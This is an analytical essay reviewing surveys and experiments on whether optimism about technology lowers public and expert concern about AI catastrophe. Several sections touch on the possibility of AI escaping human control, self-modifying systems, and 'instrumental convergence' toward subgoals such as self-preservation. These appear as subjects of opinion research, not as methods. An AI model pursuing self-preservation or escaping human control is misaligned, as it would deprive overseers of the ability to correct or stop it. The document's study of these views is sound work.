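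In the secular and liberal countries in Flanders and Nungsari's study, optimism about science and technology had a measured correlation of about 0.3 with favouring AI, so it explained about 9 per cent of the variance. But each view was measured with a single question, and unreliable answers weaken a measured correlation. If both questions had a reliability of only 0.50, the true correlation would be 0.3 / √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.6, and optimism would explain 36 per cent.

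Between a tenth and a third of the stable differences in how much people like AI may therefore come from their general view of technology. The upper figure is probably too high, because the two questions have similar wording and the link was weaker in most of the other countries. People's general view of technology probably explains even less of the differences in fear of catastrophe, since even liking AI explained only 9 per cent of the differences in fear of the singularity in Coelho and colleagues' survey.

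## Why might technology optimism lower the perceived risk of AI?

If technology optimists see less risk in AI than other people do, they may judge it safe because they like it. They may instead have noticed that most earlier alarms about technology proved exaggerated, feel that people can handle whatever technology brings, or share the opinions of a group that favours industry. Optimism may also have no effect on perceived risk, and something else, such as experience with AI, may make people both optimistic and unworried.

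### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky and how useful something is by how they feel about it. Psychologists proposed it to explain why people who see more benefit in a technology usually see less risk in it. Actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was robust and linked to a person's overall evaluation of the technology.

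Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the idea with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. If hurried people fall back on their feelings, their risk and benefit ratings should have a stronger negative correlation. The average correlation across participants was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. But when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, and that difference was only borderline significant.

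In the second experiment, more than 200 American students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. A passage on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not cover benefits. But when a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, in only 45 per cent of cases. It moved in the same direction in 23 per cent and stayed the same in the rest.

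Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). The table shows how each kind of text changed ratings of the quality it did not mention (risk or benefit), on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
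| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The high-benefit result matters most here because technology optimists already believe in the benefits. It suggests that such a belief can reduce perceived risk, though only modestly. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People might instead reason from high benefit to low risk, or might simply take "beneficial" to mean good and "risky" to mean bad.

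### Risk and benefit in 71 statements about AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues looked for the same pattern in views of AI. They surveyed 1,100 people broadly representative of Germany and gave each a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. People rated how likely each development was, how risky for them, how useful, and how positive overall.

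Across the 71 statements, average risk had a correlation of −0.52 with average benefit and −0.80 with overall value, so the developments Germans found riskier also tended to be the ones they found less useful and less welcome. These figures compare statements rather than people. The correlation across people, which is closer to what the affect heuristic describes, was −0.64, so people who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit in it.

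Brauner and colleagues also measured technology readiness, the study's closest measure to optimism. It correlated at 0.23 with perceived benefit, 0.21 with overall value and only −0.15 with perceived risk, so it explained about 2 per cent of the variance in perceived risk.

The affect heuristic fits these numbers well. If readiness lowers perceived risk only by making people like AI, its correlation with risk should be its correlation with overall value multiplied by the correlation between value and risk:

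0.207 × −0.711 = −0.147.

The observed figure was −0.152. But the opposite order also fits, in which people judge benefits and risks separately and then combine them into an overall opinion. In that case, the correlations in the study imply that readiness should correlate with overall value at about 0.20, and the observed figure was 0.21. A survey that measures everything at once can't show whether liking comes before or after the judgement of risk.

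Some ratings suggest that people did not think hard about consequences. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the risk of AI that "destroys humanity" at 42, but the risk of AI that "administers justice in legal matters" at 65. They also rated AI that creates valuable works of art as less useful than AI that destroys humanity (−38 compared with −29). A mental shortcut would produce quick reactions like these, but they also make the ratings a poor measure of fear of catastrophe.

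The affect heuristic predicts that people who favour technology will see more benefit and less risk in AI, but some evidence from China suggests that they see more of both. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) analysed a nationally representative survey of 10,294 adults and found that those who trusted automated technology more saw both greater benefits and greater risks in AI. They suggest that people who are open to AI pay more attention to information about it, good and bad. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* similarly reports that people who saw more risk in medical AI viewed it more favourably, though the researchers advise caution because their measures were closely related.

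The German study found a milder version of the same pattern. People who expected a larger number of the 71 developments to happen saw more risk in AI (a correlation of 0.21) and more benefit (0.14). Liking AI may therefore lower perceived risk while high expectations raise it, and many optimists probably both like AI and expect a lot from it.

### Learning from false alarms

Optimists may also base their confidence on past cases. People have feared many technologies that turned out to be fairly safe, so optimists may expect fears about AI to prove wrong too. Accelerationists use past panics as an argument, but ordinary people can generalise from experience without any theory. Many Americans, for example, stopped thinking of online banking as unsafe once it became familiar, presumably because most of them came to no harm.

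How much reassurance the past can give depends on which technologies count as similar. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows why. If *n* technologies have arrived without a catastrophe, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will cause a catastrophe is

1 / (*n* + 2).

If none of the earlier technologies caused a catastrophe, someone who compares AI with 50 major inventions and applies Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that AI causes one at 1/52, or about 2 per cent. Someone who thinks only three earlier technologies were powerful enough to be comparable would put it at 1/5, or 20 per cent. Both could be optimists about technology in general.

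The fact that technology has never caused human extinction is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Nobody would be alive to record such an extinction, so every surviving society will find none in its history, however large the risk was. The record on smaller harms is mixed, since asbestos and leaded petrol turned out to be dangerous. Past experience will therefore probably reassure people more about extinction from AI than about ordinary harms, even though it is weaker evidence about extinction.

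There is little direct evidence that people worry less about AI because past predictions of disaster failed. If people learned from false alarms in their own lifetimes, older people should worry less, because they have lived through more of them. Brauner and colleagues found instead that older Germans saw more risk in AI (a correlation of 0.20), and the link remained after they controlled for gender, technology readiness and knowledge of AI. But people can also learn about false alarms from books or from each other. A better test would remind a random half of a sample about failed predictions of disaster. If that half then rated the risk of AI no lower than the other half did, this would suggest that optimists use the failed predictions to justify a view they already held.

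### A sense of control

Faith in progress might reassure people by making the world seem manageable. Stavrova and colleagues found that people who believed in progress felt more in charge of their own lives, and people who feel this way may find any threat less frightening.

The German study does not support this idea. Answers to its three questions on general self-efficacy, the belief that one can deal with difficulties, did not correlate significantly with the perceived risk, benefit or overall value of AI. The sample was large enough that even a correlation of 0.10 would probably have been significant.

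That result leaves open another version of the explanation, because control over one's own life differs from human control over AI. A nurse may be confident that she can cope with a new job, yet doubt that anyone can control a system much cleverer than its makers. On average, the Germans leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI within ten years. When Brauner and colleagues asked for the most important aim of AI governance, 45 per cent chose human control and supervision, compared with 13 per cent for transparency.

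Researchers could better test whether a sense of control reassures optimists by asking people whether engineers, companies and governments can keep advanced AI under control. That explanation would be wrong if optimists were no more confident of this than anyone else, or if they worried less even when they were not confident.

### Cultural identity

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, developed the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of their group. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a person with an unpopular opinion can lose the respect of friends and colleagues. People therefore have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right. According to the theory, people who value individual enterprise and established authority tend to play down the risks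 of industry, because those risks would justify restrictions, while people who value equality and community tend to take the same risks more seriously.

Technology optimism and low concern about AI could both reflect the same political allegiance, without either causing the other. In *LLMs for health* (2026), left-wing participants saw greater risks in using AI chatbots for health questions than right-wing participants did, which offers some support for this explanation.

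Other findings fit Kahan's theory badly. In the 2021 American survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, egalitarians were more supportive of AI, whereas the theory predicts the opposite. In the Dutch study by Većkalov and colleagues, political ideology made no difference to skepticism about AI. The theory can accommodate this if AI has not yet become a matter of group loyalty the way climate change has in the United States.

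If group identity explains the link between technology optimism and low concern about AI risk, the link should grow stronger as political camps take sides on AI, especially among people who follow politics. It should also be much weaker among people with the same political loyalties than in the whole population.

### Experience with AI as a cause of optimism

Causation may also run the other way, since someone whose first months with a chatbot go well may come to think better of technology in general. In *LLMs for health*, people who had heard of AI chatbots but never used them saw fewer benefits in them than users did. But people also avoid tools that worry them. The Persistent's *Why Women Don't Trust AI* describes an Oxford-led study of around 8,000 people in Britain, which concluded that women use generative AI less than men largely because of how they see its risks to society. If concern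 reduces use, comparing users with non-users would exaggerate how much use reassures people.

Experience with chatbots can't fully explain the link between technology optimism and support for AI, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that techno-skeptics were already less supportive of AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It may explain more of the link today. Researchers could test this by surveying people before and after they start using AI. If their opinion of AI improved but their opinion of vaccines, nuclear power and technology in general did not, good experiences with AI would not be a major source of technology optimism.

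### Gender, age, knowledge and trust

Technology optimism and low concern about AI could be linked even if neither affects the other, because a third characteristic, which may be gender, influences both. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports a gender gap among American adults in February 2026. Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk* describes a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada, in which differences in risk attitudes and exposure to AI helped explain why women were more skeptical. According to Northeastern University (2026), the women in that survey were more skeptical about AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain.

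The gap is too small to matter much for technology optimism, though. In the same survey, women gave an average of 4.87 out of 10 when asked whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, and men gave 4.38, as NDTV's *Why Women Are More Wary of Artificial Intelligence Than Men* reports. A gap of that size corresponds to a correlation of perhaps 0.10 between being a woman and seeing more risk. In Germany, being a woman had a correlation of −0.21 with technology readiness. Gender alone would then produce a correlation of only

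−0.21 × 0.10 = −0.02

between readiness and perceived risk. The same calculation for age, using the German figures, gives −0.22 × 0.20, or about −0.04. That is more than a quarter of the observed −0.15.

Knowledge of AI seems to matter more than enthusiasm for technology. Brauner and colleagues measured AI readiness, which covers how well people understand AI and how able they feel to use it. When the regression included age, gender and AI readiness, technology readiness no longer significantly predicted perceived risk, but it still predicted perceived benefit. People who know AI well may simply happen to like technology, while their knowledge is what reassures them. Alternatively, enthusiasm for technology may lead people to learn about AI, which then reassures them. In that case, controlling for knowledge removes part of a real effect of enthusiasm.

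Trust is harder to use as a control, because different kinds of trust have different effects. Ding and colleagues found that people who believed automated systems were benevolent saw less risk in AI, whereas people with a generally trusting stance saw more. Combining the two in one score could make trust appear to have no effect.

A control variable can also reveal a hidden link. *LLMs for health* found that more educated participants saw greater risks in health chatbots. If education also makes people more optimistic about technology, then optimists will include many well-educated people who know about the risks. Researchers would then underestimate how much optimism lowers perceived risk unless they compared people with the same education.

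### Experiments that change beliefs about AI

Experiments can avoid most of these problems. When researchers decide at random who reads a message, readers and non-readers should differ in gender, knowledge or trust only by chance, so a difference in their answers must come from the message.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, some read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's rating of AI's environmental impact by 21 points and the negative message lowered it by 29.

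Views on regulation changed much less. According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, but the average reduction of 4.2 points was not significant at the 5 per cent level, even with a one-sided test (p = 0.069). Of the positive messages, only the version attributed to a news outlet had a significant effect, a reduction of 6.0 points. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points.

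The effect on broader opinions is more relevant to the affect heuristic. People who read the negative message also became more pessimistic about AI's impact on humanity, by 10.5 points. Those who read the positive message became only 1.8 points more optimistic, which could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues note that the positive text was mainly about energy use in buildings and the negative text about AI more generally, which might account for the difference between the two effects.

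*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines on one topic (AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits) or read none. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

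Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and found that it did not do so consistently. Their reported regressions therefore concern the warnings. Ratings from the group that read about AI's benefits could in principle show whether good news about AI lowers fear of catastrophe, but they appear only in a chart.

Hearing an hour of argument may change people's minds more than reading a few headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of a Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction and then answer objections. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. They were told to assume that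 AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

People who knew little about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. Of the 15 who knew a little, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down. People with little knowledge may rely on general impressions that a good argument can easily displace. But the audience had chosen to attend, the study had no control group, and Soares was one of its two authors. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was expected.

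All these studies changed what people believed about AI, but none tried to change their view of technology in general. A paragraph about energy use is unlikely to change that view. The researchers didn't measure general technology optimism afterwards, so it is unknown whether it changed. They also didn't report whether optimists and pessimists reacted differently to the same message. That comparison would at least show whether a person's outlook affects how they take in news about AI.

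In a more direct experiment, people would read about the successes of vaccines, clean water and electric light, with no mention of AI, and answer questions about both technology and AI some weeks later. The experiment would need a very large sample. Suppose the reading raised technology optimism by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of optimism lowered worry about AI by 0.2 standard deviations. The readers and a control group would then differ in worry by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group. The total would be nearly twice the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

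## Can people favour technology in general and still fear AI?

Many people favour technology in general and still fear AI. This doesn't disprove a link between technology optimism and low concern, because optimists can worry less than pessimists even if many people in both groups worry.

An invented survey of 1,000 people shows how the two fit together.

| | Worried about an AI catastrophe | Not worried | Total |
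|---|---|---|---|
| Technology optimists | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Technology pessimists | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

Here 60 per cent of the optimists are worried, compared with 80 per cent of the pessimists. The correlation between optimism and worry is −0.21, so optimism does predict lower concern. But most optimists are still worried, and they make up 53 per cent of all the worried people, so anyone who assumed that a worried person must dislike technology would be wrong more often than right.

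### Approval of technology and fear of AI in 2026

When YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult US citizens in February and March 2026, 62 per cent said that technology had affected their own lives positively, and 11 per cent said negatively. For computers and the internet, 72 per cent each said the effect was positive, compared with 30 per cent for AI. At least 32 per cent of Americans (62 minus 30) were therefore positive about technology's effect on their lives but not about AI's.

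By September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 per cent expected more good than harm. Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves.

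Other 2026 polls measured different opinions. In the Pew survey in Roser's comparison, far more Americans were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac similarly found that 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

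### What the same person believes

These totals cannot safely be combined, because YouGov and Quinnipiac interviewed different people about half a year apart. If 62 per cent of a single sample approved of technology and 73 per cent feared for human survival, at least 35 per cent would have to do both, because the figures add up to 135. YouGov also used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased.

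YouGov's own question about extinction gives a much lower minimum. In its survey, 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Between 3 and 41 per cent of respondents must therefore have had both this concern and a positive view of technology's effect on their lives. Among people with that positive view, the share concerned about extinction could be from 5 to 66 per cent.

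The gap between YouGov's 41 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent probably comes partly from wording. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than a prediction that technology will end the human race. Public warnings about AI in the months between the two polls may also have raised concern.

Two answers from the same poll are a better guide to how many people hold both views. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 80 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI and 35 per cent were excited about it, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. At least 15 per cent must have been both, which is more than two fifths of those who were excited. The September figures imply that at least 7 per cent of people, about a fifth of those who expected AI to do more good than harm in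 their daily lives, were also concerned about human survival. The true shares are probably higher, since these minimums assume the smallest possible overlap between the groups.

To find the true shares, we would need a cross-tabulation, which splits the answers to one question by the answers to another, as the invented table does. No pollster seems to have published one that splits fear of extinction by approval of technology in general. YouGov published a related one for people who had ever worked in the technology industry, and 43 per cent of them were concerned about technology ending the human race, almost the same as in the whole sample. People can work in the industry without being optimistic about technology, but they presumably like it more than average. If liking technology strongly reduced this fear, they should have been noticeably less worried.

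### Why a stable outlook can't explain a fast rise in concern

Concern about AI has risen quickly in some groups. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. The figures are now 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Roser notes that in Pew's surveys, Americans who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one by 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry has also grown in Britain.

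Optimism about technology can't explain a rise in worry about AI if the optimism itself hasn't changed. Even a large fall in optimism would have only a small effect on worry. In the invented survey, each fall of 10 percentage points in the share of optimists would raise overall worry by only 2 points. If every optimist became a pessimist, worry would rise by 12 points, from 68 to 80 per cent, which is less than the 19-point rise among American liberals.

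News and arguments that affect optimists and pessimists alike are a more likely cause. If a series of alarming incidents made another 15 per cent of each group worry, 75 per cent of optimists and 95 per cent of pessimists would be worried, or 83 per cent overall. Optimists would still be 20 points less worried than pessimists, and nobody would have changed their mind about technology in general.

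People's outlook might still affect how they respond to the news. Only liberals became more worried in YouGov's surveys, as Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would predict if political camps had started to take sides on AI. But the split is smaller on other questions. In the Pew survey, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years, then fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. A stable disposition would not produce this pattern.

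### Researchers who expect AI to turn out well

Many AI researchers have also been optimistic while still judging the danger to be serious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their answers predate today's AI systems. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

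Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68.3 per cent of the researchers. Of these optimists, 48.4 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. Across all respondents, 57.8 per cent did so. The share among the researchers who were not optimists must therefore have been

(57.8 − 0.484 × 68.3) / (100 − 68.3) = 0.78,

or 78 per cent. So optimists were clearly less likely to take extinction seriously, with a correlation of about −0.28. But because there were so many of them, they made up 57 per cent of the researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. This is much the same pattern as in the invented survey.

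Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a researcher who assigns a 60 per cent probability to extremely bad outcomes can assign at most 40 per cent to good ones. The researchers were also optimistic about AI specifically, rather than technology in general. But if people can expect AI to turn out well and still fear it this much, people who favour technology in general probably can too.

Despite their optimism, the researchers were also divided over how fast AI should progress. About 38 per cent thought faster progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, and 35 per cent preferred slower progress. But 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

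### Open and closed questions

A later survey seems to contradict this. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in 92 countries, collected in June and July 2024. When asked to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, only about 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent) were more common answers.

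The 3 per cent figure is a narrow count. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control (whether AI does what people want and stays under their control), 2 per cent named advanced AI and 1 per cent named human disempowerment. Together these answers come to about 10 per cent at most, because some answers received several codes. Karanam, who did most of the coding, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure is incomplete, but concludes that such fears are still a small part of the concerns raised.

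The two surveys produced different results largely because they used different questions. Answers to an open question about people's greatest worry don't record their other worries. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5 per cent chance but worried more about misinformation, because it is already happening, all of them would appear to take extinction seriously in a survey that asked for probabilities, but none would in one that asked for their greatest worry. The real surveys are more consistent than their headlines suggest, because false information was also the top concern among the 11 scenarios in Grace and colleagues' survey, where 86 per cent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

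Closed questions can exaggerate concern. They introduce a risk that respondents may never have considered and ask for a number, which readers may mistake for a careful estimate. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

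The definition of catastrophe matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But its examples of catastrophe include a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which is far less severe than extinction.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a question about extinction or severe disempowerment, while the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median of about 50 per cent to nearly the same question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and answered more than two years after the researchers did. Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited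 took part, and under 8 per cent of those O'Donovan and colleagues invited, so neither survey necessarily represents the field.

### Enthusiasm and fear with a common cause

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that believing artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable went with both enthusiasm and fear. About half of the researchers they surveyed believed this, though the survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Tech Brew (2025) reports that these researchers were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and saw more benefits than risks overall. But 5 per cent of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable.

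This fits the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, in which people who expected more from AI saw both more risk and more benefit in it. But O'Donovan and colleagues compared groups, so the believers who wanted faster development may not have been the same people who feared extinction.

A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, reviewed by O'Donovan and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that individuals hold both views. It grouped respondents by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. The largest group of scientists, 40.9 per cent, saw high levels of both, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Only 20.6 per cent of the scientists fell into the plainly positive group. The risks the scientists had in mind may not have included extinction.

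### What experts disagree about

If many experts share the same hopes for technology, something else must explain why only some of them fear catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs, one in which AI is a tool that people can control and another in which it is an agent that they may not be able to control. Average agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI was 3.4 out of 5 among experts who wanted to build AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it.

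Many of Field's experts held more mixed views than the two clusters suggest. Of these experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate these risks. At least 20 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible. An engineer might think that the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent, which is far lower than people generally claim but still too high to ignore.

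Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Of the experts Field surveyed, 63 per cent had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which explains about 5 per cent of the variance. Fear may also lead people to read the literature. When Field gave the experts short texts about AI to read, their opinions hardly changed.

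Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about AI experts in general, but they do show that experts can hold these combinations of beliefs.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to identify the conclusions and premises in statements about AI's risks from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

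| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

People can favour technology in general and still fear AI, as the dispute between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrates. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and that good AI systems will help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a system that modifies itself, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. A person could easily share LeCun's enthusiasm for technology and Yampolskiy's forecast, because a general belief in progress doesn't imply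 that people could recover from such a failure.

Some guests argued both sides. In 40 of the possible pairings of an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one, the same guest made both, though perhaps sometimes in interviews years apart.

Koçak and colleagues note that they analysed the reasons people express, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded them. Optimism about technology might make LeCun's forecast seem more plausible to people before they examine the evidence, and so could influence the debate even if nobody mentions it. The study also covers guests on a single podcast, most of whom are practised at arguing, so the public may reason differently.

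### Laboratory leaders who hope and fear

Some of the people building the most advanced AI also fear it, as do some writers on progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has published essays on what AI could do for health and prosperity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024) and on its dangers (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That estimate is compatible with moderate optimism as Danaher defines it.

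Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, expressed a similar mix of views in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which they say speeds up scientific discovery and helps people find treatments for diseases. But they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They justify both building AI and limiting it by saying that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future.

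Their fear depends on high expectations of technology. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Only someone who thinks engineers may build such a system has much reason to worry about this.

Critics can object that these statements serve commercial interests. A warning that a product might overpower humanity also advertises its power, and limits agreed among leading companies could make it harder for newcomers to compete. The limits might also burden the companies very little, since OpenAI expects that they could loosen over time. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. O'Donovan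 and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a financial stake. The public seems to share this scepticism, since 74 per cent of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

But a financial motive doesn't make a fear insincere or mistaken. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, an academic researcher, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Warnings can also hurt a company by alarming customers and encouraging governments to intervene.

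A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its leaders' sincerity than their written statements. Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If OpenAI delayed a profitable model under an agreed limit while a competitor released one, that would be strong evidence that he means it. The November proposal is weaker evidence of what he and Brockman privately believe, though it sets out a coherent case for wanting both more AI and a limit on it.

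## What do technology founders and investors want from regulation, and why?

Technology founders mostly oppose strict regulation of business, and the best evidence suggests they do so partly on principle, not only for profit. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives in February 2017. They did not ask about an AI catastrophe, so their results do not measure fear of AI.

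The researchers drew names at random from Crunchbase, a professionally run database of people in the technology industry. They tested questions on some of these people, then registered their predictions before contacting 4,245 others. Of these, 691 (16 per cent) replied, and the researchers excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the rest were millionaires. The sample contains too few founders of failed companies, probably because their e-mail addresses no longer worked.

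For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political party donors, many of whom had given very large sums, and 1,636 members of the public. Only about 70 people in the public sample were millionaires, so comparisons between founders and other rich people are rough.

### What the founders wanted

On most issues, the founders were at least as liberal as Democrats. About 75 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 per cent had supported Donald Trump. Most favoured higher taxes on incomes above a million dollars (83 per cent), universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82 per cent), free trade agreements (87 per cent) and same-sex marriage (96 per cent).

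Technology founders' views on regulation were much closer to those of Republican donors. About 82 per cent of founders thought it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier. Seventy-four per cent thought labour unions should have less influence, compared with 33 per cent of Democrats in the public and 18 per cent of Democratic donors. Most founders (70 per cent) also opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

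Broockman and colleagues then had people choose between four combinations of regulation and redistribution, where redistribution meant taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes.

| Preferred combination | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight regulation and redistribution | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
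| Redistribution only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Tight regulation only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |

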